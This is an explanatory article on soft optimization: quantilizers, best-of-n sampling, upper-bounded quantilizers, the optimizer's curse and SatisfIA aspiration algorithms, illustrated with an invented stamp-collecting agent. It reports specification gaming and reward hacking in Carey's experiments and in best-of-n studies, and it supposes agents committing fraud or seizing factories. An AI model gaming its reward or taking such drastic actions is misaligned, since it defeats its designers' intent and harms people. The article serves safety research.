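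An agent can keep the overall factor at 10 by using a larger q at each step, but then it gains little. Over five steps it has to keep the top 63 per cent of the base distribution at each step, and over a hundred steps the top 98 per cent, which is almost the same as copying people. The agent can gain more for the same factor of 10 by drawing once from a distribution over complete plans. The designers then need to supply that distribution, and the agent has to estimate the value of each complete plan. An algorithm can do the calculation efficiently if hidden harms attach to the individual situations the agent passes through and add up, but the trading example already gave reason to doubt that assumption.

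### Carey's experiments

In the same 2019 paper, Carey tested whether quantilizing helps against specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated reward while failing to do what the designer wanted. He adapted three standard simulated tasks and gave the agents a misleading reward in each:

- In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish as quickly as possible. The agents' reward was how far to the right the car was at each moment. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
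- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward. The reward was how far it leaned forward on average. The maximizing agent leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's own score, but the designer didn't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely. The maximizing agent trapped the ball.

The base distribution consisted of recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the misleading reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared these agents with one that imitated all the recordings and one that learned to maximize the misleading reward.

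The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the maximizing agent in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this holds in all three only for the maximizing baseline.

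The pattern doesn't match the theory well either. Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden effect can't be positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey points out that his agents had only samples from the base distribution and learned only to approximate the quantilizer's choices. The number of recordings may also have mattered, since with q = 0.01 the Hopper agent could learn from about 38 and the pinball agent from about four.

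These were small networks on simple tasks, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They do support the modest claim that imitating the better part of human behaviour is safer than maximizing a bad score. They don't show whether a quantilizer would be safe when the base distribution contains a rare catastrophe, because the worst failures in these tasks were a stranded car or a fallen robot.

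### Best-of-n sampling as a close relative

Developers of language models widely use a method close to quantilization, called best-of-n sampling, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model (a second model that predicts how good an answer is) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model's ordinary answers serve as the base distribution, and the score as the estimated value.

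Best-of-n has the same kind of limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can return an answer a only if at least one of the n draws is a, which has probability at most n · γ(a). So no answer becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw from γ, and the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm grows by a factor of at most n.

For the stamp plans, best-of-10 is slightly safer than the 0.1-quantilizer but much less useful. Its probability of harm is 9.6 per cent instead of 10 per cent. However, it places a bulk order only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the quantilizer. This is because in about a third of cases none of the ten draws comes from the top tenth. With 100 draws the probability of harm rises to 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost 100 per cent.

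A larger n can therefore improve the results at first and then ruin them. Suppose that people would value the fraud at −500 stamps and the seizure at −2,000, while the other four plans are worth the stamps they bring in:

| Number of draws | True value to people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | −420 |

The true value is highest at n = 4, because the extra draws up to that point mostly replace doing nothing with buying stamps, while later draws mostly find the harmful plans. If the seizure were much worse, the best number of draws would be 1, which means copying the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 has the same cap as best-of-4 and achieves a true value of 68, but its true value also falls as q shrinks.

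*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in language models. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. The paper's remedy is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty about each answer and subtract it from the answer's score, which penalizes unfamiliar answers. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples increased. The correction changes the scores but not the selection rule, so it helps only to the extent that the uncertainty estimates identify the reward model's mistakes.

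Accuracy doesn't always fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, stronger selection distorts the model's answers without improving them. Since there is only one peak, designers can search for the best n if they can measure true quality as they go. They can do this for maths problems by checking the answers, but going past the threshold to find it isn't safe when a plan might cause a disaster.

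*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that this kind of failure occurs on some datasets but not others, and uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to work out when. When n is large, the selected answer almost always has one of the very highest scores, so more samples help if most answers with those scores are correct, and hurt if most are wrong answers that the reward model overrates. In the stamp example, all the plans in the top 1 per cent of the base distribution are harmful, so the agent becomes almost certain to do harm as n grows.

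## What changes when a quantilizer also has an upper bound?

In the stamp task, a quantilizer does harm because it keeps the top of the base distribution, which contains the fraud and the seizure. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Alex Altair asked *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* If the purpose is to avoid extreme actions, the agent could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles of ordinary behaviour and leave out the top 1 per cent.

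Designers can also state the upper limit as a score. Let t be the threshold and u the upper bound. The agent discards every plan whose own estimated value is below t or above u, and draws from the remaining plans in proportion to their base probabilities. Write q for the total base probability of the plans that reach t, and r for that of the plans above u. The plans inside the range then have a total base probability of q − r, and the agent takes each of them with probability

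B(a) = γ(a) / (q − r).

A quantilizer with an upper bound takes only plans that fall inside the allowed range. If no plan does, it has nothing to choose from, so the designers have to supply a fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

These limits apply to each plan separately. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives a bounded set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. Only the average over everything the agent might do has to fall inside that set. A limit on the average is looser, since an agent can meet it by mixing plans that lie outside the range on either side.

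### The stamp plans between 100 and 150

Suppose the designers choose a range from 100 to 150 expected stamps. The bulk order, the fraud and the seizure reach 100, so q = 0.10. The fraud and the seizure exceed 150, so r = 0.01. Only the bulk order is left, and the agent places it every time. (These figures, like the others for the stamp task, are calculations from the invented table and not published results.)

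| Plan | Probability without upper bound | Stamps contributed | Probability with upper bound | Stamps contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in bulk | 90% | 99 | 100% | 110 |
| Commit fraud | 9% | 90 | 0% | 0 |
| Seize printing factories | 1% | 10,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 10,189 | | 110 |

The upper bound cuts the probability of harm from 10 per cent to zero and the expected number of stamps from 10,189 to 110. By the agent's own score that is a 99 per cent loss, but all the lost stamps came from fraud or a seizure. The expected number of honestly bought stamps rises from 99 to 110. An agent that copied people would buy about 37 on average, so the bounded agent is still much better at the task than the people it learned from.

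The trade is less attractive if some high-scoring plans are honest. Suppose a retiring dealer would give 5,000 stamps to anyone who asked. The upper bound excludes asking the dealer along with the fraud, because the rule depends only on a plan's estimated value. This doesn't matter if the designers need about 100 stamps for an exhibition, but if they want as many as they can honestly get, they lose 4,890. An upper bound therefore suits tasks for which a certain amount is enough. It is a real drawback for a task such as vaccinating people, where more is better as long as the method is acceptable.

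### What happens to the 1/q guarantee

The derivation of Taylor's guarantee carries over with one change. The bounded agent divides by q − r where the plain quantilizer divides by q, so no plan becomes more than 1/(q − r) times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For any cost c that is never negative,

E<sub>B</sub>[c] ≤ E<sub>γ</sub>[c] / (q − r).

In the stamp task, the worst-case factor rises from 1/0.10 = 10 to 1/0.09, or about 11.1. The agent draws from a smaller part of ordinary behaviour, so it departs further from that behaviour as a whole.

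Jeremy Gillen proved a more general version in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). If an agent gives each plan a weight L(a) and chooses plans with probabilities proportional to γ(a) · L(a), its worst-case factor is the largest weight divided by the average weight under the base distribution γ. When L is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, the average weight is q − r, which gives the factor above. The general version also covers bounds with soft edges. For example, if the bulk order has a weight of 1, the fraud 0.1 and the seizure 0, the average weight is 0.0909 and the worst-case factor is about 11.0. The agent would commit fraud about 1 per cent of the time.

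Designers can keep the factor from rising by lowering the threshold to make up for what they cut off. If they remove the top 1 per cent of the base distribution and keep the next 10 per cent, the factor stays at 10. The agent then orders in bulk with probability 0.9 and online with probability 0.1, which does no harm and yields 108 stamps on average. A comment on *Explained simply*, the introduction to quantilizers, proposes a similar rule that samples between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the 90th up. On the stamp plans, that agent would choose bulk and online orders equally often and collect 100 stamps on average.

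Altair also asked why the agent should sample when it could take the action at the 99th percentile. Sampling matters because q − r in the formula shrinks towards zero as the range gets narrower. Suppose the action at the 99th percentile is a particular order from one supplier, which one person in 10,000 would place. An agent that always places that order makes it 10,000 times as likely as it is among people. If the supplier turns out to sell stolen goods, this agent buys them every time, while an agent that samples from the whole top tenth would buy them once in 1,000 runs.

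### Where the harm lies

A higher worst-case factor does not mean that the agent does more harm. That depends on which plans are harmful. Let C<sub>in</sub> be the part of the base distribution's expected cost that comes from plans inside the range, and C<sub>top</sub> the part that comes from plans above the upper bound. The plain quantilizer has an expected cost of (C<sub>in</sub> + C<sub>top</sub>)/q, and the bounded one has C<sub>in</sub>/(q − r). Rearranging shows that the upper bound lowers the expected cost exactly when

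C<sub>top</sub> / r > C<sub>in</sub> / (q − r).

In words, the plans above the bound have to be more harmful on average than the plans inside the range.

The stamp task meets this condition easily, because all the harm comes from the top 1 per cent. If harm is evenly spread, the bound makes no difference. For example, if every plan in the top tenth carries the same 5 per cent risk of a data breach, the agent runs a 5 per cent risk with or without the bound.

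The bound makes things worse if the harm lies mostly inside the range. Suppose bulk orders paid for with stolen cards make up 0.002 of the base probability. These orders yield about 110 stamps, like any other bulk order, so they fall within both limits. Their probability is 0.002/0.10 = 2.0 per cent without the upper bound and 0.002/0.09 = 2.2 per cent with it. If the fraud and the seizure are also possible, the bound is still well worth having, since it reduces the total probability of harm from 12 per cent to 2.2 per cent. If the plans above 150 are all honest, like the dealer's gift, the bound only removes harmless plans and makes the stolen-card orders slightly more likely.

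When the cut is small, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, because the expected cost can fall to zero but can rise by a factor of at most q/(q − r), which is 1.11 in the stamp task. A larger cut is riskier. For example, removing the top 5 per cent of the base distribution while keeping the same threshold would make any harm in the remaining half of the range twice as likely.

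Actions inside the range could realistically still cause harm. A commenter on *Explained simply* doubted that sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile would help much, and expected that most cases would have bad actions in that region too. *AISC team report*, written by a team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp about Goodhart's law, gives a mathematical example in which a score equals the true value plus an error, and the error can come from three sources with different averages. As the score rises, the expected true value goes down and up again several times, a pattern the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster". The team concludes that selecting by score can go wrong at intermediate scores as well as at extreme ones. In the stamp task, the sources of error could include card theft, which inflates scores a little, and hacking, which inflates them a lot. An upper bound at 150 would exclude only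 the hacking.

### What a proof would need

The entry *Would it help to cut off the top few percent of a quantilizer's distribution?* on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info says that the cut probably would help, but that proving this would require many further assumptions about the score, the base distribution or both. It gives this as the reason Taylor's paper doesn't discuss the idea. The entry adds that a change that doesn't fit the mathematics may still be a good idea for a practical system.

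The condition in the previous section is an example of such an assumption. Taylor's framework leaves it out because its designers don't know where the harm is. In that framework an upper bound is a mistake, as Carey's restatement of Taylor's optimality theorem shows. Assume that hidden effects are never good and that ordinary behaviour loses at most k on average through them. Then, for any strategy, some pattern of hidden losses that fits these assumptions leaves the agent no better off than the plain quantilizer's guarantee at the same worst-case factor.

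The stamp task shows how misleading that comparison can be. The plain quantilizer with the same factor as the bounded agent has q = 0.09, and it collects about 11,309 stamps on average. Suppose again that the harm from the fraud and the seizure exactly cancels the stamps they bring in, so that the average hidden loss in the base distribution is k = 1,009. The guaranteed values are then:

- 11,309 − 1,009/0.09 ≈ 98 for the plain quantilizer;
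- 110 − 1,009/0.09 ≈ −11,101 for the bounded agent.

The bounded agent's guarantee is very low because it must hold even if bulk orders cause all the hidden losses. In fact they cause none, so the agent's true value is 110, while the plain quantilizer's is 98, the same as its guarantee. The theorem is correct, but designers who follow it here would pick the worse agent. They should follow it only if they have no idea whether buying stamps in bulk is more dangerous than seizing factories.

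Gillen shows that a different assumption can make an upper cut optimal. His agent knows that its estimates are imperfect, and it has a probability distribution over each policy's true value. He assumes a limit on how surprising the true values would be to the agent, on average over ordinary behaviour. Surprise means the negative logarithm of the probability density the agent gave to the true value. The agent then chooses the mixture of policies that does best in the worst case this limit allows.

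The limit on surprise matters because a disaster is less surprising where the agent is very unsure. If the agent thinks seizing a factory might be anything from a catastrophe to a triumph, learning that it is a catastrophe is only mildly surprising, so the worst case can include it. Learning the same about a bulk order would be very surprising and would use up much of the limit. The best mixture therefore avoids policies whose value is very uncertain, and if those score highest, it excludes the top-scoring policies. If the assumption instead limits the average distance between the estimated and the true value, as Taylor's does, a loss of a given size uses up the same amount of the limit wherever it occurs, so the best mixture is always a plain quantilizer.

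The evidence that the cut can be optimal comes from toy examples. Gillen computed the best mixtures numerically for an artificial distribution, using a made-up limit on the agent's errors that was more than ten times the actual expected loss. The examples show that a reasonable assumption can justify an upper cut, but not how often that assumption holds for real tasks. In an answer to Altair's question, Gillen says he isn't entirely happy with this kind of worst-case reasoning, and that taking the action at the 99th percentile intuitively seems fine under slightly different assumptions.

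### Where to set the bound

An upper bound excludes plans only if it is below the estimated maximum, and it may have to be far below to exclude every extreme plan. In the stamp task, a bound at 90 per cent of the maximum, or 900,000 stamps, excludes the seizure but admits the fraud, whose probability rises slightly from 9 to 9.1 per cent. To exclude the fraud as well, the bound has to be below 1,000 stamps, which is a tenth of 1 per cent of the maximum. Extreme plans can differ from each other by far more than ordinary plans do, so a bound just below the most extreme plan can still admit the others.

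A bound set as a fraction of the maximum also changes when the agent discovers a plan that yields more stamps. Suppose the designers set it at 0.015 per cent of the maximum, which gives the intended 150. Later the agent finds a way to get a billion stamps, perhaps by taking over every printing works in the world. The bound rises to 150,000 and allows the fraud, although the designers still need only about 100 stamps. So this kind of bound gets looser as the agent becomes more capable, which is when people would most want it to hold. It can also be too tight. If the agent knows of no plan better than the bulk order, a bound of 90 per cent of the maximum is 99 stamps, which is below the threshold of 100, so no plan is acceptable.

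An absolute bound, such as 150 stamps, depends on how much the designers need, so discovering a more powerful plan doesn't change it. But the designers have to understand the scale of the score well enough to choose a number that ordinary plans stay under and drastic ones exceed. This is easy for stamps, where the gap between 110 and 1,000 is wide, but hard when the score is a probability of success. In the example of painting a car pink, an ordinary plan might score 0.98 and a drastic one 0.9999, so a small error in either estimate could put that plan on the wrong side of the bound.

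Altair's version cuts by base probability, so the designers remove the top 1 per cent of ordinary behaviour without needing to know the scale of the score. A plan that almost nobody would carry out doesn't move the cut, however powerful it is. But the designers have to know how common harmful behaviour is. Suppose that 3 per cent of people would commit fraud or seize factories, and 7 per cent would order in bulk. Removing the top 1 per cent leaves a range of nine percentage points, two of which are fraud, so the agent commits fraud 22 per cent of the time.

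The following table compares the three kinds of bound, with the threshold at 100 throughout. It assumes the billion-stamp plan has a negligible base probability.

| Upper limit | Probability of harm, original plans | After the agent finds the billion-stamp plan | If 3% of people would do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% of the maximum | 9.1% | 10% | 29% |
| 150 stamps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
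| Top 1% of base probability removed | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The absolute bound does best here because the example has a clear gap between harmless and harmful scores. If the harmful plans scored 140, neither the absolute bound nor the bound at 900,000 would have any effect. A cut by base probability would still remove a third of the harmful plans in the last column, provided they ranked above the bulk orders.

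In practice, a cut by base probability becomes a cut by score. A comment on *Explained simply* describes how a developer could build a quantilizer today by training a model to behave in a way the developer considers safe, sampling from it, and using a reward model to estimate the score at a given percentile. The system then draws actions and rejects those that score too low. With an upper bound, it also rejects those that score too high, which takes little extra computation. When q − r = 0.09, the system needs about 11 draws on average to get an acceptable action, compared with 10 without the upper bound.

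The upper percentile is harder to estimate than the lower one because few sampled plans reach it. In a sample of 100 plans, there is a 37 per cent chance that none comes from the top 1 per cent. A developer who froze the cut-off after such a sample might place it a little too low, which would exclude some good plans but wouldn't admit bad ones. A sample that happened to contain several frauds would put the cut-off too high.

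### Errors in the estimates

So far the agent has predicted the number of stamps correctly. When it makes mistakes, the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased.

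In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the best option. It shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for values two standard deviations apart.

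More options make the effect stronger. Suppose the stamp collector compares 100 plans that would each yield 100 stamps, and its estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a maximizer would on average expect about 125 stamps from the plan it picks but get only 100.

An upper bound hardly helps with this problem. If the 100 plans are equally likely under the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the ten highest estimates, which average about 117. Removing the single highest estimate lowers that average by less than one stamp, because the agent also chose the other nine for their high estimates. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the same overvaluation for any uncertain option that someone accepts because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold.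 In this example, a threshold of 100 alone raises the average accepted estimate to about 108. A range from 90 to 110 would remove the bias, but only because it happens to be centred on the true value and so admits underestimates and overestimates equally.

A plan can also fall short of its estimate and still be the best choice. In the example with 100 equal plans, the maximizer gets 100 stamps whichever plan it takes. Suppose instead that the true values vary, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the errors are as large as before. The best correction then moves every estimate halfway back to 100, so a plan with an estimate of 125 is worth 112.5 on average and one with an estimate of 140 is worth 120. The plan with the highest estimate still has the highest expected value, even though its estimate is too high. An upper bound at 130 would exclude good plans without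 preventing any harm.

*AISC team report* examines when this stops being true by combining true values and errors from distributions with heavier or lighter tails. Very large values are more common in a distribution with a heavier tail. In most combinations, the expected true value kept rising with the score. It stopped rising only when the errors had heavier tails than the true values and tails at least as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. In that case, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from a very high true value.

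The team found a stronger effect when some plans are much harder to predict than others. In one of its examples, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the typical error varies randomly between actions. The best actions to choose have scores quite close to 0, and the expected true value at very high scores falls back towards the average. Something similar would happen with stamps if true values varied around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and estimates had a standard error of 10 for familiar plans and 500 for exotic ones. An estimate of 1,000 almost certainly belongs to an exotic plan and is such weak evidence that the plan's expected value is still about 100. A familiar plan with an estimate of 115 has an expected value of 107.5 and is the better choice. An upper bound of 150 would rightly exclude the exotic plan, even if the agent cared only about stamps.

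An agent that knew all these distributions wouldn't need an upper bound to protect against these errors. It could correct each estimate and take the plan with the highest corrected value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used a correction based on hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This pulls each estimate towards what is typical of similar options, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. But the AI Safety Camp team concluded that correct beliefs about the errors defeat Goodhart's law only for mistaken ones to bring it back. Gillen makes a similar point under Altair's question. If designers knew the distributions of the true values and of a heavy-tailed error, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile, but the result is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about those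 distributions. An upper bound is cruder but requires less knowledge. Designers can set it at 150 without knowing how wrong the agent might be about factories.

Harmful plans can pass the upper bound when the agent underestimates their effects. Suppose the agent estimates that breaking into a distributor's computers would bring in 120 stamps, because it has overlooked that the same computers control deliveries to the whole country. The plan would really yield hundreds of thousands of stamps, but it passes both limits because they apply to the estimate, not the actual result. This reverses the optimizer's curse, in which a maximizer favors plans it has overestimated. An upper bound removes the drastic plans whose power the agent recognizes and leaves those it has underestimated.

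The bound can still be useful against such plans if most of the estimates are roughly right. Suppose the agent misjudges one in ten of the factory seizures in the base distribution, estimating that each would yield 120 stamps. These misjudged seizures have a total base probability of 0.0001, which brings the total for the range to 0.0901. The agent then seizes a factory in about 0.11 per cent of runs, roughly a ninth of the plain quantilizer's 1 per cent. The zero in the earlier table holds only if the agent never makes this mistake. Ordinary noise of ten stamps or so can't produce an error by a factor of thousands. Such an error requires a gap in the agent's understanding of the world, and the same gap may affect many of its estimates.

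A narrower range does little against this failure, and it excludes good plans. If the agent's estimates of the bulk order have a standard error of 10, the order has an 84 per cent chance of falling inside the range from 100 to 150, but only a 38 per cent chance of falling inside a range from 105 to 115. The narrower range would exclude the misjudged break-in at 120, but not one at 112.

### Tasks that need unusual plans

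According to another answer to Altair's question, the upper cut is reasonable for some tasks but doubtful for others. The cut prevents disasters in a single choice if most of the danger comes from rare actions with scores at about the 99.99th percentile, and if actions at the 99th percentile are good enough for the task. Stacking blocks, the answer's example, is such a task, and so is buying stamps. But people also hope to use capable AI systems for things that hardly any human could do, such as curing cancer, and an agent can't do these if it restricts itself to what people ordinarily do.

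Applying the rule at every step can turn fairly ordinary behaviour into unusual results. The same answer points out that 100 actions in a row at the 99th percentile don't add up to a policy at the 99th percentile. They lead to situations that people seldom or never reach, where the guarantee no longer applies in its simple form. The answer also suggests, without proof, that moderation at each step might still bring some benefit that nobody yet understands well.

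Cutting the top 1 per cent of options at each step makes the multiplication of risks slightly worse. Over five steps, the worst-case factor for a particular sequence rises from 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 to (1/0.09)<sup>5</sup>, or about 169,000. The cut also doesn't stop the five-step takeover of a factory's computers. The bolder option makes up the top tenth of ordinary behaviour at every step, so it still makes up all of the 9 per cent that the agent chooses from, and the agent completes the takeover every time. An upper bound on the value of the complete plan would exclude the takeover if the agent predicted that it would yield more than 150 stamps, but to apply that bound the agent has to keep track of the whole task while it chooses one step at a time.

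## How can an agent keep an expected value within bounds over many steps?

To keep the expected Total of a whole task within a range, an agent needs to know at each step which actions leave that range achievable. The SatisfIA project has developed algorithms for this.

SatisfIA makes the two-sided range the agent's entire task, rather than adding an upper bound to an agent that otherwise tries to raise its score. The project calls such ranges aspirations. In its example, an AI system that manages the climate would have the task of keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output, rather than maximizing some complicated function of the two. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes the approach as related to satisficing and quantilization but largely complementary to them.

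The measured quantity doesn't have to be something people want more of. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* mentions global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the position of the agent's thumb. If the Total is a dieting client's overall change in weight, a sensible target might be minus five kilograms, while the highest and lowest achievable Totals would both be terrible.

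### Why the agent doesn't compare complete policies

In principle, the agent could list every policy, calculate the expected Total of each, and pick one that falls inside the range. But that list is far too long except in very small tasks. Dima and colleagues simulated artificial tasks with ten steps, two available actions at each step and two possible results of each action. Such a task has 349,525 situations in which the agent might have to choose between the two actions. Even without counting policies that choose at random, that makes 2<sup>349,525</sup> policies, a number with more than 105,000 digits.

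The same task has only about 1.4 million combinations of a situation, an action and a result, so a method that looks at each combination once is practical. The SatisfIA algorithms do this by working backwards. At the end of the task, nothing more can change, so the remaining Total is 0. One step earlier, the agent can calculate the highest and the lowest expected Total that each action makes possible, and it continues in this way back to the start. For the highest values, the calculation is

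Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (δ + V<sub>max</sub>(s′)), summed over all possible next situations s′,

V<sub>max</sub>(s) = the largest Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a) among the available actions a.

Here s is the current situation and δ is the expected change in the measured quantity from s to s′. The lowest values, Q<sub>min</sub> and V<sub>min</sub>, come from the same calculation with "smallest" in place of "largest". The situation's feasibility interval runs from V<sub>min</sub>(s) to V<sub>max</sub>(s), and the action's runs from Q<sub>min</sub>(s, a) to Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a). To find the upper ends of these intervals, the agent has to work out how to maximize the Total, even though it has no instruction to do so.

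The agent can achieve any expected Total inside the feasibility interval of the first situation, but none outside it. The easiest way is to toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize the Total throughout. For a target of 110 stamps, the agent would seize the printing factories with a probability of 0.00011 and otherwise do nothing. The expected Total would be exactly right, but the method is very dangerous. As *Aspiration based designs 2* points out, an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Tossing the coin again at every step would make extreme Totals less likely in a long task, but every action would still be extreme.

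### How the algorithm carries a target forward

The project's basic algorithm uses the feasibility intervals to find less extreme actions. It starts with an exact target E for the expected Total, and repeats these steps until the task ends:

1. Give each available action its own target. If E lies inside the action's feasibility interval, the action's target is E. If not, it is the end of the interval nearest to E.
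2. Pick one action whose target is at most E and another whose target is at least E. Such a pair always exists if E is feasible.
3. Calculate the probability p = (E − E<sub>low</sub>) / (E<sub>high</sub> − E<sub>low</sub>), where E<sub>low</sub> and E<sub>high</sub> are the targets of the two actions. If they are equal, set p to 1/2.
4. Take the action with the higher target with probability p, and the other one with probability 1 − p.
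5. Observe the new situation.
6. Calculate how far along its feasibility interval the chosen action's target was, as a fraction λ. The new target is the value that lies the same fraction λ of the way along the new situation's feasibility interval.

The agent rescales targets in step 6 but not in step 1, because rescaling in both can make the outcome vary more. Suppose the agent can buy either no apple or one apple on each of two days, and its target is one apple. If it also rescaled the target in step 1, it would aim for a total of half an apple after buying none on the first day, and one and a half after buying one. It would then toss a coin on both days, and half the time it would end up with either no apples or two. Under the actual rule, the target stays at one apple whatever the agent does on the first day. It therefore buys an apple on the second day only if it has none, and always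 ends up with exactly one.

### Shopping for apples

*Aspiration based designs 2* illustrates the algorithm with a household robot that buys apples. From home, the robot can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay where it is. Walking always gets it there, but public transport arrives before the market closes with probability 2/3. At the market, the robot buys either three apples or six.

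| Action at home | Fewest expected apples | Most expected apples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

The figures for public transport are 2 (2/3 of three) and 4 (2/3 of six). The feasibility interval at home runs from 0 to 6, because the robot can stay home and buy nothing or walk and buy six.

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. Public transport keeps this target because 2.5 lies inside its interval. Walking gets a target of 3, the nearest value it allows, and staying home gets 0. If the robot picks staying home and walking as its pair, it walks to the market with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6 and buys three apples there, which gives 2.5 apples on average.

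If the robot instead picks staying home and public transport as its two options, p is 1, because public transport has the right target. The value 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on arrival the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The robot meets this target by buying six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. The average over all trips is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

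| Apples brought home | Walk or stay home | Public transport |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/6 |

Both choices meet the goal, but the results vary much more with public transport, even though the robot could choose it without tossing a coin.

The rescaling makes up for the trips on which the robot comes home with nothing. If the robot kept the target of 2.5 when it reached the market, it would buy three apples, the smallest amount on sale, and its average over many trips would be only two.

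A target of 3.5 apples is within the range of expected values for both walking and public transport, so the robot can toss a coin between them. If it walks, its target at the market is still 3.5, and it buys six apples with probability 1/6. If it arrives by public transport, its target is 5.25, and it buys six with probability 3/4.

### What the guarantee requires

The SatisfIA researchers prove that the expected Total equals the target if the target starts inside the feasibility interval and the world model gives the correct probability of each action leading to each new situation. Like the algorithm, the proof works backwards from the end of the task, when the remaining target and the remaining Total are both zero. At each earlier step, the probability p makes the two actions' targets average out to the current target. The rescaling then makes the new targets, plus the changes in Total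 along the way, average out to the chosen action's target.

The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong, and the result can be too high or too low. Suppose public transport always reaches the market in time, but the robot's model gives each trip a one-in-three chance of failing. With a target of 2.5 apples, the robot aims for 3.75 on arrival and brings home 3.75 on average, 50 per cent more than it should. If public transport reaches the market in time on only one trip in three, the average falls to 1.25. The algorithm has no step that would detect or correct such an error.

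Designers can reduce this problem in repeated tasks by adjusting each new target to earlier results. In the example, the household eats about 21 apples a week and wants a reserve of five, so it sets the target at 21 + (5 − x), where x is its current stock. A surplus from one trip lowers the next target, and a shortfall raises it, so errors don't keep adding up as long as the household can still set a feasible target. This correction isn't possible in a task that the agent carries out only once, such as changing the climate.

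The amounts can also vary a lot around the correct average, as the trips by public transport show. The household can accept this if apples keep well and the amounts average out over several weeks, though *Aspiration based designs 2* notes that the household would also want the variation to be small.

### From an exact target to a range

Few tasks require an exact average. To average exactly 2.5 apples, the robot has to toss a coin or use unreliable transport. If the household accepts any average from 2 to 3, the robot can walk to the market and buy three apples every time.

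The project's first algorithm for ranges replaces each target in the basic algorithm with an interval. Each action gets the interval closest to the current one that fits inside its feasibility interval, which may be narrower than the current interval but never wider. The agent chooses p so that the midpoints of the two actions' intervals average to the current midpoint. After each step, it rescales the lower and upper ends separately. If the world model is correct and the whole aspiration interval is feasible at the start, the expected Total will fall inside it.

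But this algorithm makes no use of the leeway that a range allows, because every step preserves the midpoint, so the expected Total always equals the midpoint of the original range. In the stamp task with a range from 100 to 150, the midpoint is 125. The bulk order yields 110 stamps, which is within the range, but the agent still has to raise the average by 15, and only the fraud and the seizure yield more than 125. If it mixes the bulk order with fraud, it commits fraud in about 1.7 per cent of runs. If the designers ask for at least 100 stamps and set no limit below the maximum, the midpoint is 500,050, and the agent seizes the factories about half the time.

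Dima and colleagues avoid this in their 2024 algorithm. The agent first picks one candidate action by any method the designers prefer. It gives this action as much probability as the range allows, and adds a counteracting action only if it needs one. If the agent picks the bulk order, it now places that order every time. If it picks the fraud, it can still commit fraud in up to 15 per cent of runs and do nothing in the rest, since 0.15 × 1,000 = 150. The choice of candidate therefore matters for safety, and the researchers propose several criteria for it.

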